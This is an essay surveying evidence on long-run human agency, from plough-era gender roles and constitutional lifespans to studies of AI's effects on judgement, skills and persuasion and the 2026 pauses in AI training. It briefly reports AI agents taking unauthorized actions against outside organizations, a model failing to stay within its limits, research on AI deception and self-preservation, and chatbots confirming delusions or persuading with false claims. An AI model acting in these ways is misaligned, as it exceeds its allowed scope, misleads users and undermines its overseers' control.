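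The economist Ester Boserup thought that plough farming led to a belief about where women belong, which survived after most people had left farming. Ploughing takes more upper-body strength than hoeing and is harder to combine with watching children, so in societies with ploughs men did most of the field work and women worked at home. Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013) tested Boserup's idea in *On the Origins of Gender Roles*. They estimated what share of each country's people descend from plough users by matching 1,265 ethnic groups to a map of the world's languages. After allowing for differences such as climate, they found that the share of women in the labour force is about 12 to 16 percentage points lower if everyone in a country descends from plough users than if nobody does.

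Women whose ancestors used the plough might have stayed at home because of old laws rather than old beliefs. Children of immigrants in Europe and the United States help separate the two explanations, because they grew up under the same laws as their neighbours. Those whose ancestors used the plough still had less egalitarian views about gender, and the women among them were less likely to work. But the plough can't explain differences within Western Europe, where nearly everyone's ancestors used it. Women's work there also changed greatly in the twentieth century, so a belief that has lasted for many centuries can still weaken within a lifetime.

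Farmers who adopted the plough were not trying to keep women out of office jobs. If these studies are right, they are good evidence of path-dependence but not of long-run agency, because the people whose actions had the lasting effects did not intend them.

### Whether the statistics hold up

Both studies compare places, and neighbouring places tend to be alike. Norway and Sweden have similar incomes, religions and climates, so counting them as two independent observations overstates the evidence. Many things also change gradually from one region to the next, and two such things will often be correlated even if neither affects the other.

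Unrelated characteristics can appear related when nearby places resemble each other. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Conley and Kelly (2024) simulated 250 towns scattered over a square and gave each town two unrelated characteristics, both of which tended to be similar in nearby towns. A standard test should find a significant relationship by chance about 5% of the time, but it found one in 38% of their simulations.

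Conley and Kelly retested a leading result from each of 30 persistence studies, after removing broad geographical patterns and allowing for the similarity of neighbours. Only two results remained significant at the 5% level. The p-value, which is the chance of seeing a relationship at least as strong if there were no real effect, was 0.24 for the slave trades and 0.18 for the plough. A less conservative test that they also consider adequate gave 0.09 for the slave trades. Kelly's *Understanding Persistence* reports that simple controls for geography also typically cut the estimated effects by more than half.

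A high p-value does not show that an effect is absent. Conley and Kelly say that the legacy of history could be overwhelming or trivial, and that the data cannot show which. The economic historian Hans-Joachim Voth, in *Persistence*, questions the criticisms and concludes that persistence is real, though he grants that the field has problems with misattributed causes and with p-hacking (trying many analyses and reporting the ones that work). He has a stake in the dispute, and he co-authored one of the two results that passed Conley and Kelly's main test. That result links incomes in parts of Spain to how active the Inquisition was there.

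The two sides agree about more than this exchange suggests. Becker, Boll and Voth (2026), in *Testing and Correcting for Spatial Unit Roots in Regression Analysis*, provide software for detecting spurious relationships between places, so a leading defender of these studies now helps other researchers check them. The collapse of states such as Kongo shows that the slave trades did great damage at the time, and this evidence doesn't depend on a regression. But it doesn't show how much of today's poverty the slave trades explain.

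### How long constitutions last

Constitutions are a more direct test of long-run agency, because their drafters mean to bind later generations. Thomas Jefferson thought the dead should not rule the living, and suggested that every constitution expire after 19 years. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* that only half last longer than that. *Well Constituted Constitutions* (University of Illinois, 2007) puts the average at about 10 years in Africa and 12.4 in Latin America.

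If a constitution had the same chance of failing each year whatever its age, and half failed within 19 years, the chance of one lasting T years would be

S(T) = 2^(−T/19)

On this estimate, a constitution has about a 2.6% chance of lasting a century and about a one in seven quadrillion chance of lasting a thousand years. An old constitution's real odds are probably better, because many constitutions fail very young. The Local, reporting on a paper by Ginsburg and Melton, says that 14 of the 900 national constitutions ever enacted have lasted 100 years, though many of the others were enacted less than a century ago.

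In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) find that wars and other crises destabilize constitutions, and they treat ambitious leaders as a main threat. Good design lowers the risk. Ginsburg and Melton think Norway's 1814 constitution has lasted because it is fairly easy to change. Members of parliament propose an amendment after one election and vote on it after the next.

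But a constitution that survives by changing doesn't preserve all its founders' choices. The Norwegian constitution of 1814 banned Jews from the country, and parliament removed the ban in 1851. The founders passed on their way of making decisions more successfully than the decisions themselves. This should encourage anyone who wants later generations to keep their own agency, but disappoint a founder who wanted to determine the future.

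### Four attempts to restrain technology

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons failed. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb three years later. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. About nine have them now, and South Africa built six and then dismantled them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 has limited the spread of nuclear weapons partly because bomb-grade uranium and plutonium are hard to make, and the plants that make them are hard to hide. Both superpowers also wanted few nuclear rivals, and countries such as Japan and West Germany had American protection. Israel and Pakistan felt threatened, did not trust anyone else to protect them, and built the bomb.

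Biological weapons are much easier to hide. The United States renounced them in 1969, partly because it already had nuclear weapons and partly because cheap weapons of mass destruction would mostly help its weaker enemies. The 1972 convention banned them everywhere, but without inspections. The Soviet Union joined and secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and for years the government blamed contaminated meat. The ban worked best on countries that saw little use for the weapons, and it failed to stop the Soviet Union, which wanted them.

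In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues asked other scientists to pause some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, in case the experiments created a dangerous microbe. As far as anyone knows, everyone complied. In February 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety precautions under which most of the work could resume. Few laboratories could do these experiments, governments paid for most of them, and scientists lost little by waiting seven months. Biologists influenced how genetic engineering began, but they weren't trying to prevent it, and regulators relaxed the rules as the work came to look safer.

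Restraint on human cloning has lasted longer. Many countries banned it after the announcement of Dolly the sheep in 1997, and nobody has credibly reported a cloned baby. People had little reason to break the bans, since few want a clone and Dolly was the only live birth from 277 reconstructed eggs. Editing the genes of embryos has more appeal, because it might prevent disease or eventually enhance healthy people. He Jiankui did it anyway in 2018, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. For now, most couples at risk of passing on a disease can screen their embryos instead, so they lose little by not editing them. Restraint on editing may weaken if the technique becomes safe and offers something that screening cannot.

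In these cases, people gave up a technology when they lost little by doing so, or when others could see whether they were cheating. None of the cases involved something that was very profitable, easy to hide and useful to nearly every company and army. AI fits that description only in part, because the data centres that train the largest systems are about as hard to hide as uranium plants. But a finished system is easy to copy, and the rewards for using it could be enormous.

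### Abolition and contingency

The abolition of slavery is a harder test, because slavery was profitable and existed in many societies for thousands of years. If slavery would have ended anyway, the campaign against it is weak evidence that people can steer history. It therefore matters whether abolition was contingent, meaning that it could easily have gone otherwise.

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues that abolition was contingent. He relies on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, whose book *Moral Capital* (2006) asks why Britons who had long disliked slavery began to organize against it only in the 1780s. Brown argues that the American Revolution made slavery a matter of national reputation, as each side accused the other of hypocrisy about liberty. Quakers and evangelical Christians, who had their own reasons to campaign, could then win support from people who wanted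 Britain to look virtuous. If the war had gone differently, this opportunity might not have arisen, and slave owners in North America and the Caribbean would have remained allies within one empire. MacAskill concludes that slavery could plausibly still be widespread today.

If Britain abolished slavery for economic reasons, the campaign against it mattered less. The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that abolition came once Britain's Caribbean colonies were in decline and its manufacturers no longer needed them. Others argue that industrial economies in general do better with wage labour, since free workers can move to where they are most useful and have more reason to learn skills.

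The timing of abolition counts against Williams's version. Seymour Drescher argued in *Econocide* (1977) that Britain's slave economy was still growing when Parliament banned the trade in 1807. In 1833 the government agreed to pay slave owners £20 million, about 40% of its annual spending, which suggests that slavery still had economic value. The more general version is also open to objection, since Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union both used forced labour on a vast scale in the twentieth century, so industry does not seem to make such labour impossible.

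Economic change could still have made abolition easier. Britain was rich enough to bear the cost, and its navy was strong enough to press other countries to follow. Enslaved people also made slavery harder to sustain by winning their freedom in Haiti and staging a large revolt in Jamaica shortly before the act of 1833. These factors make it less likely that everything depended on a few British activists, though they don't show that the campaign was unnecessary.

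Several northern American states began to abolish slavery at about the same time as the British campaign started. Quakers on both sides of the Atlantic wrote to one another, so these events were not independent, and their timing is weak evidence for a common cause that would have ended slavery sooner or later. The evidence that when and how slavery ended was contingent is much stronger than the evidence that slavery might never have ended. Even a delay of fifty years would have affected millions of people. If Nunn is right, abolition ended the slave trades but not their effects, so deliberate influence and accidental persistence can both operate on the same institution.

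### Dafoe on technological determinism

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than people's choices do. Many historians and sociologists reject it. They point out that the bicycle design that became standard depended partly on who the customers were. When inventors were still trying out designs, young men liked the fast, dangerous machines with a huge front wheel, while other riders wanted something safer.

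In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe argues that both sides can be right at different scales. Someone who studies one workshop over ten years will see people making choices, while someone who compares continents over a thousand years will see most surviving societies end up with similar weapons, factories and bureaucracies. Dafoe attributes this convergence to the kind of competition that Assadi thinks spread farming. Societies that refuse technologies or institutions offering wealth or military strength tend to lose ground unless they copy the winners.

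Dafoe calls this military–economic adaptationism. It implies that people have more choice when competition is weak. Japan's rulers restricted firearms and did little to improve them for most of the two centuries after 1650, when the country had few foreign enemies. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan acquired modern weapons and industry within a few decades.

The theory fits the restraint on cloning, since cloning people would not help a country win a war. It fits nuclear weapons less well, because they give a great military advantage, yet dozens of countries that could probably build them have not. As Dafoe could reply, alliances seem to protect many of these countries from the competition that would otherwise force them to build the weapons. But people negotiated those alliances, so the amount of competition depends partly on choice. Abolition similarly suggests that a dominant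 power can act against its economic interest and make its rivals do the same.

The theory can also be circular. If historians count a technology as advantageous because it spread, competition will seem to explain every technology that did. To test the theory, they would have to measure the advantage before they knew the outcome. Where they can't, the theory is more useful as a reason to expect resistance to fail under strong competition than as proof that past resistance had to fail.

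### Survivors and short records

Historians mostly study what survived or became famous. Norway's constitution attracts attention because it has lasted 200 years, but some constitutions would last that long by luck. If each had a 1.5% chance of failing each year, about five in a hundred would reach 200 years, so one constitution's age is weak evidence that it was well designed. Historians can also miss cases of restraint. If researchers quietly decided not to develop something, there may be no record that it was possible, so the famous cases could make restraint look rarer than it was.

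The historical record is also very short. Even if an institution had lasted for the 5,000 years since writing was invented, its chance of ending each year could plausibly be 0.06%. At that rate, it would last about another 1,700 years on average and have practically no chance of lasting a million. But the risk could also be low enough for the institution to last a million years. No statistical method can determine which is true from 5,000 years of data without an assumption about how the risk changes over time.

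AI might change that risk in any case. Most of the constitutions in these data failed in a world where rulers died and soldiers could rebel, and Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could remove both causes of change. If they are right, even a perfect record of how long past institutions lasted would lead us to underestimate how long future ones could. The history of restraint might lead us to overestimate how well future bans would hold, because past bans relied on human officials who could expose cheating, refuse orders or change their minds.

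## Evidence from present AI systems and the people who use them

Whether people could enforce a ban on AI depends partly on their judgement and skills, and since about 2025 researchers have been measuring how AI affects both. Researchers can use these studies to check individual steps in the arguments about how people might lose control, such as the claim that people hand their judgement over to AI when it is convenient. Many of the experiments last an hour or less and the longest studies last a few years, so they cannot measure anyone's control over the next thousand years. Losing a skill is also different from losing control of the future. A doctor who gets worse at finding polyps still has a say in the future of civilization, and she may improve again with practice.

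### Judgement in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude over about a week in December 2025. They call people situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. A prisoner who sees his situation clearly and acts on his own values is not disempowered in this sense, even though he has very few options.

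Transcripts rarely reveal what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured each conversation's potential to lead to one of these outcomes. To protect privacy, they had a version of Claude read the conversations and rate each one from "none" to "severe". The model also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user who regretted sending a message the AI wrote.

| What the AI could distort | Example of a severe case | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs of actual harm |
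|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance | 0.01% to 0.1% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.018% |

These rates are low, but 100 million chatbot conversations a day would include about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The potential was greatest in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of use. In one common pattern, a user asks whether her partner is manipulating her, gets a confident verdict based only on her account, and then decides whether to leave him.

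The study is better evidence of where the problem occurs than of how common it is, because percentages as small as 0.076% are sensitive to rating errors. If Claude wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as a severe distortion of beliefs, false alarms would make up about two thirds of that figure. Over 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that doesn't measure how often it makes this mistake. The study also misses some harm, since people who act on bad advice may never return to the conversation to say so.

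In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. This held even when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but not when they had acted on the AI's words and regretted it. A company that trained its AI only to please users might therefore make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model of the kind that companies use to score answers during training. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change how common disempowering answers were. Conversations with disempowerment potential became more frequent in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kind of person who leaves ratings may also have changed.

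The approval ratings give some support to the worry of Mitelut and colleagues that people can lose agency while feeling that they are the ones deciding. They don't show that humanity is losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is about people having fewer ways to affect the economy and the state, which could happen even if their beliefs were accurate and their values authentic. Sharma and colleagues suggest a possible link between the two problems. If teams of people and AI outperform people working alone, but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from those values before AI replaces anyone. Their data do not test this.

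### Learning with AI

In Caosun and Aral's model, how much skill people keep depends on how much they practice while using AI. Experiments suggest that people practice little when the AI supplies the answers. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. Those with AI understood the library less well, were worse at reading code and finding errors in it, and were not significantly faster on average. Anthropic, which published the experiment, has also found that AI can speed up some tasks by 80%, so the lack of a clear gain in speed may be specific to learning something new.

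InfoQ's *Anthropic Study* (2026) reports that, among the experiment's 52 participants, those with AI scored 17% lower on the test than those without it. Developers who asked the AI about concepts scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. But the developers chose how to use the AI, so the higher scores may partly reflect greater existing skill.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a larger trial with a similar result, in which Bastani and colleagues had about 1,000 high-school students practise mathematics with or without GPT-4. The students with GPT-4 did 48% better than the others during practice but 17% worse in a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this loss.

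Poor results without AI do not always mean that someone has lost a skill. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), researchers asked 354 people to solve 15 fraction problems. About half had an AI assistant for the first 12, then lost it without warning. On the last three, they did worse and were less persistent than people who had worked alone throughout. Hardly anyone forgets how to add fractions within one session, so they more likely had not warmed up by solving the earlier problems themselves, or had got used to making less effort. The effect might disappear by the next morning or build up over years of use, and a single session cannot show which.

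People who use AI may also remember less of their work because they spend less time on it. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compares 55 students who wrote programs with or without AI. Right afterwards, 85% of those who had worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 48% of those who had used it. Two days later, the figures were 65% and 45%. On one task, however, the students without AI had worked nearly twice as long, and people tend to remember something better when they spend longer on it. The loss would still matter if time explained it, because saving time is a large part of why people use AI.

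Not every experiment finds a loss. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), people who read code with AI scored 3.22 out of 4 on a quiz about it, and people without AI scored 3.23. Both groups scored so high that the quiz could hardly have detected a difference. People using AI reacted 11.2% more slowly in a test of mental load, but the two groups' ratings of their own effort did not differ significantly.

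People may therefore misjudge how AI affects them, and so may their employers. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found in an experiment with logic puzzles that people's results with AI overstated how well they then did alone. Those who had asked for help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had never asked, although weaker solvers may have asked more often. Comparing the same students' homework and exams doesn't isolate the effect of AI either, because exams also differ from homework in format, stakes and timing (*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, 2026). A ministry that wants to know whether its staff could take back a decision from AI would have to test them without it.

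### Doctors before and after AI

Colonoscopy provides some of the best evidence on experienced professionals, because clinics record how often doctors find growths. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 doctors who had each performed over 2,000 colonoscopies. Their clinics introduced AI that helps detect polyps, but used it for only some patients. In examinations without AI, doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of cases in the three months before the clinics introduced AI and 22.4% in the three months after.

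This is a fall of about a fifth, and it happened much faster than skill fades in Caosun and Aral's examples. If AI caused it, the doctors may have changed how they look at the screen rather than forgotten what an adenoma looks like. Zhou mentions an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when AI was on. But the patients before and after also differed, and the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking.

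A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who used AI and then stopped. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of examinations before, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, the results showed that AI helped these doctors while they had it and left them about as good as before. The experienced doctors' rates showed no clear change, at 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%.

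Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any decline may end once doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian results are also compatible with a smaller loss, of up to 24% in the experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp, compared with the Polish study's estimated fall of 31% in the odds of finding an adenoma. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) even reports that trainees who learned with AI did better in later colonoscopies, but it included only six doctors.

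AI can also extend what doctors can do. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish breast-screening trial with nearly 106,000 women. Doctors who had AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard procedure, and had 44% less reading to do.

In another trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors with access evidently kept to their own judgement, but real patients would have been better off with GPT-4's diagnoses. If similar gaps appear in real clinics, hospitals will have a good reason to take the decision away from doctors, however skilled the doctors remain.

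### Persuasion

People can keep their skills and still have someone else shape what they want. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how well AI changes minds in nearly 19,000 typed conversations. In most of these, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after talking with an AI or a human persuader. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

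The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI moved it by a further 4.6 points. Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, whether or not the claims were true, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up.

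AI also had the advantage when real money was involved. After a conversation about the charity Save the Children, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus. Canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence. But paid volunteers typing with strangers and donating pence are in a situation quite different from that of people arguing with friends over dinner or choosing a government.

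Most of the effect also wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people about the policies again, usually about ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. If the AI's effect fades at a steady rate, it halves about every three and a half months, so a single conversation would leave almost nothing after a few years. People who talk to AI every day might be affected much more, but the study did not test repeated persuasion on the same issue. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that companies could also gain influence by deciding which positions their AI will argue for. This is close to the agenda control that Moon and Boudreaux describe, and it would work even if everyone had equal access to AI.

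### Delegation inside an AI company

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of deception, self-preservation and other traits that could help an AI escape human control. They rated loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a judgment about the strength of the evidence, not a probability. Most of the evidence comes from artificial tests, and it covers systems only up to mid-2025. They excluded cases where people delegate decisions because they trust AI or because their competitors delegate too, so the review is not evidence about whether people are handing over control.

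In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Humans still supervise the work that Claude leads. Anthropic made the estimate itself, using its own models to rate the work, and it has a commercial interest in making Claude look capable. Even if the figure is accurate, six months of growth is too little to tell where it will level off.

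The quality of supervision also matters. Shen and Tamkin found that developers who learned with AI were worse at finding errors in code, a skill that supervisors of AI need. The share of work led by AI doesn't show how often supervisors catch a mistake or reject Claude's plan. The override rates that Boudreaux suggests watching would be better evidence of who is deciding.

### The slowdowns of 2026

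In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI agents had taken unauthorized actions against outside organizations. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as it announced on 18 August. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). On 3 September OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model.

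Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the industry should slow down together. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic unilaterally committed to accepting the evaluators, and the news agency ANI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's Sam Altman had promised to do the same. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, though Meta had delayed one of its own models, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

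Later in September, OpenAI paused more of its work on its most capable models and said it would resume training only when it was confident additional safeguards were in place. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, adds that the company dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits it was given.

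On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord has no legal force, and the Associated Press called it an agreement to "self-police". Trump also promised that day never to "stifle" AI. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force".

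These events show that people can still stop a training run and withhold a product that would probably have earned a lot of money. This is good evidence against the claim that humans have already lost control of AI development. But each pause was one company's decision about its own models, and the pauses known to have ended lasted only weeks. Rivals did not wait, and Google announced a new frontier model, with restricted access at first, the day after the accord. Anthropic had already dropped a pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Amodei's call for coordination fits Assadi's argument about competition.

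A short pause can be adequate, just as an airline can be right to ground its planes for only the two weeks it needs to fix a fault. A pause should be judged by whether the AI companies resumed because their safeguards were ready or because their rivals were catching up. The public mostly has to rely on the companies' own account of their reasons. Outside evaluators could help to settle the question if they were free to publish what they saw.

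Long-run agency would require people to be able to pause AI again decades or centuries later, when they may depend on it far more. When AI leads a quarter of a company's research, people can continue most of the work after switching it off, but the same pause would stop nearly all the research if AI led nearly all of it.

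## Surveys and experiments on what people believe

People are unlikely to pause AI to keep human control unless they expect to lose that control and mind losing it. Surveys and experiments can measure these expectations, but not whether they are correct. They can also show what people mean by "human nature".

### The everyday idea of human nature

Most people use the phrase "human nature" without having defined it. In *Exploring the Folkbiological Conception of Human Nature*, Linquist, Machery, Griffiths and Stotz (2011) looked for the idea behind the phrase by asking people with no training in biology about birdsong. They described eight kinds of song by varying whether the song was fixed or depended on what a male had heard as a chick, whether it was typical of the species or differed between males, and whether it had a function, such as attracting a mate. The participants judged whether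 a song was innate, in the bird's DNA or part of its nature.

In an earlier experiment with the same design, each of these features made people more likely to call a song innate. The 2011 study also found that people distinguish between the three descriptions, taking "innate" and "in its DNA" to imply that the trait is typical of the species.

Someone who hears that scientists have found a gene for a trait may wrongly conclude that everyone has the trait. Lactase persistence, the ability to digest lactose in adulthood, is genetic, but most adults lack it.

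Linquist and colleagues think people hold an unstated theory in which some traits express an animal's inner nature and its surroundings impose the rest. Anyone who thinks this way will probably treat technology as external to human nature without considering evidence about stone tools or milk. So if human nature seems obviously separate from technology, that may only reflect how people think about animals in general.

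But people might judge humans differently from birds. Berent, Platt and Sandoboe (2019) also asked about human traits in *People's Intuitions About Innateness*. Across eight experiments, people thought knowledge, such as knowing that objects hold together, was less likely to be innate than emotions or sensory and motor abilities. The more closely they associated a trait with thinking, the less innate they thought it was. Even when the researchers presented the traits as innate, people doubted that the ones involving thought would emerge spontaneously.

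This looks like a bias, because the participants kept their view even though it contradicted what they had just read. It also affects Fukuyama's best reply, that human nature includes a capacity for technology. Such a capacity would consist largely of planning, imitating and teaching, so people may assume that it comes from culture whether or not it does.

### How news about AI changes the answers

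In 2023 the psychologists Santoro and Monin published experiments on whether reading about AI changes what people think is essential to being human. They listed 20 human attributes, according to *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI, What Does It Mean to Be Human?* (Simmons, 2023). They classed ten as shared with AI, such as using language, using logic and remembering things, and ten as distinctive of humans, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love. The psychologists checked this division with 200 people, who rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20, but by a small margin on the shared attributes and a large margin on the distinctive ones.

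About 800 people then read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees, and rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes higher. The researchers had also expected this group to rate the shared attributes, such as logic, lower, but it did not.

Santoro and Monin call this the "AI effect", and they found it in four experiments with nearly 5,000 people in total. The participants read about AI shortly before ChatGPT made language models familiar, and Santoro and Monin wonder whether people who now use such tools every day would react the same way. Some of the distinctive attributes may also seem less distinctive now that chatbots joke and companies give them personalities. Ratings given right after reading an article may not last a week.

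Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, got a different result from 920 people in China. They studied agency in the psychologists' sense, the capacity to think and act, including planning and communicating. In their first experiment, one group read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency, another read that robots were still primitive, and a third read nothing. Everyone then rated seven agency-related abilities from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans). The average rating was 4.65 in the group that read about capable robots, 5.20 in the group that read about primitive robots, and 5.01 in the group that read nothing.

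In a second experiment, with 350 people, ratings of agency fell by a similar amount, from 5.27 to 4.85. Ratings of the capacity for desires and emotions hardly changed, at 6.19 and 6.12. People who read about capable robots also felt more strongly that the line between humans and machines was blurring, and this feeling accounted for about a fifth of the drop in agency ratings. In a third experiment, Xu and colleagues changed the feeling directly by telling some people that robots' behaviour showed humanlike agency and others that the underlying mechanisms were fundamentally different. The average rating was 4.63 in the first group and 4.84 in the second, a small difference in the expected direction.

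In the American experiments, people kept the threatened traits and promoted the others, while in the Chinese ones they seemed to demote the threatened traits. Xu and colleagues suggest that the earlier studies found no demotion because they asked about things machines have long done, such as computing and detecting sounds. This explains only part of the difference, since both lists include communicating, and Santoro and Monin's also includes language and logic.

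The scale is a more likely explanation for the lower ratings. It compares humans with robots, so a person who learns that ChatGPT can plan may lower her rating of planning because she now thinks it is more essential to robots, even if her view of humans hasn't changed. Santoro and Monin asked only about being human, so their experiments are better evidence on how people's idea of humanity changes.

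Other studies suggest that the effect depends on the kind of machine people have in mind. Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024), in *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, report that encountering language models made people think more highly of their own minds but regard mental attributes as less uniquely human. According to *AI-induced dehumanization*, people who see social and emotional abilities in a machine tend to attribute a humanlike mind to it. They then tend to see real people, such as employees, as less human and to treat them worse. When the machine had abilities that no human has, the effect reversed.

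It is harder to tell whether years of living with AI have any such effect. Pan, Xu and Ward surveyed 487 people aged 13 to 19 and found that older teenagers attributed less agency and feeling to humans than younger ones did. But teenagers' views of people change for many reasons as they grow up, and a survey at one point in time cannot separate those reasons from the influence of AI.

### If the idea of being human depends on machines

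Monin points out that when people compared themselves with animals, they took pride in language and reason. Now that machines can hold a conversation, people put more weight on love and morality. The everyday idea of being human therefore seems to depend partly on what people compare themselves with, which is currently a technology.

The experiments count against the claim that ordinary people already have a fixed idea of human nature which philosophers only need to write down. They do not show the stronger claim that every definition of human nature has to refer to technology. Human nature in Machery's sense depends on evolutionary history, so reading an article about AI would not change it.

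A shifting idea of human nature also makes some predictions impossible to test, such as the prediction that AI will never take over what makes us human. If people stop counting each ability as distinctively human once a machine has it, the prediction will always seem to be coming true, even if AI ends up making every important decision. Anyone who wants to find out whether humans are losing something has to name it beforehand, for example the power to dismiss a government or to shut down a data centre.

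Santoro and Monin's participants did not drop anything from the list, so this is a danger but not yet an established pattern. If Xu and colleagues are right that people come to see planning and acting as less central to being human, people might also object less to leaving them to machines, though the experiments did not test that.

### What experts and the public expect

In the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, the Pew Research Center and Elon University asked experts whether AI systems in 2035 would "be designed to allow humans to easily be in control" of most technology-aided decisions relevant to their lives. Of the 540 technologists, researchers, business leaders, policy people and activists who responded, 56% said no and 44% said yes (Pew Research Center, *The Future of Human Agency*, 2023).

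Pew and Elon invited people from a database, and 540 chose to reply, which is why Pew calls the exercise nonscientific. The 12-point gap therefore describes only those respondents and doesn't show what most experts thought, even in 2022. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 4 points either way, so a 12-point gap would be meaningful, but that margin accounts only for chance in who gets picked, not for who chooses to reply.

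The question is also about what designers will allow, which differs from what people will do. Paul Jones, an information scientist at the University of North Carolina, observed that people can override a search engine's default settings but mostly don't. He could have answered yes to the question as worded and still expected machines to make most choices.

A yes-or-no answer to the question also can't show whether respondents mean personal or collective control, or which humans they expect to have it. Sam Lehman-Wilzig of Bar-Ilan University in Israel expected people to have personal AI that largely follows their own values, while AI runs public policy without them. J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University thought the real question would be which humans are in control, and whether anyone holds them responsible.

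Elon later surveyed the public as well. The Center Square's *Elon poll* (2025) reports that more than half of the 1,005 American adults surveyed expected AI to affect core human capacities more negatively than positively over the next ten years. The 12 capacities included empathy, deep thinking and people's sense of individual agency. That sense can differ from the agency people actually have. Mitelut and colleagues warn that people may feel they have agency when they don't. Conversely, a worker who feels powerless may still have a vote that counts.

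The poll accompanied the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Being Human in 2035*, for which Elon University researchers asked experts how AI might affect essential qualities of being human. The experts replied between 27 December 2024 and 1 February 2025 and were also not a random sample.

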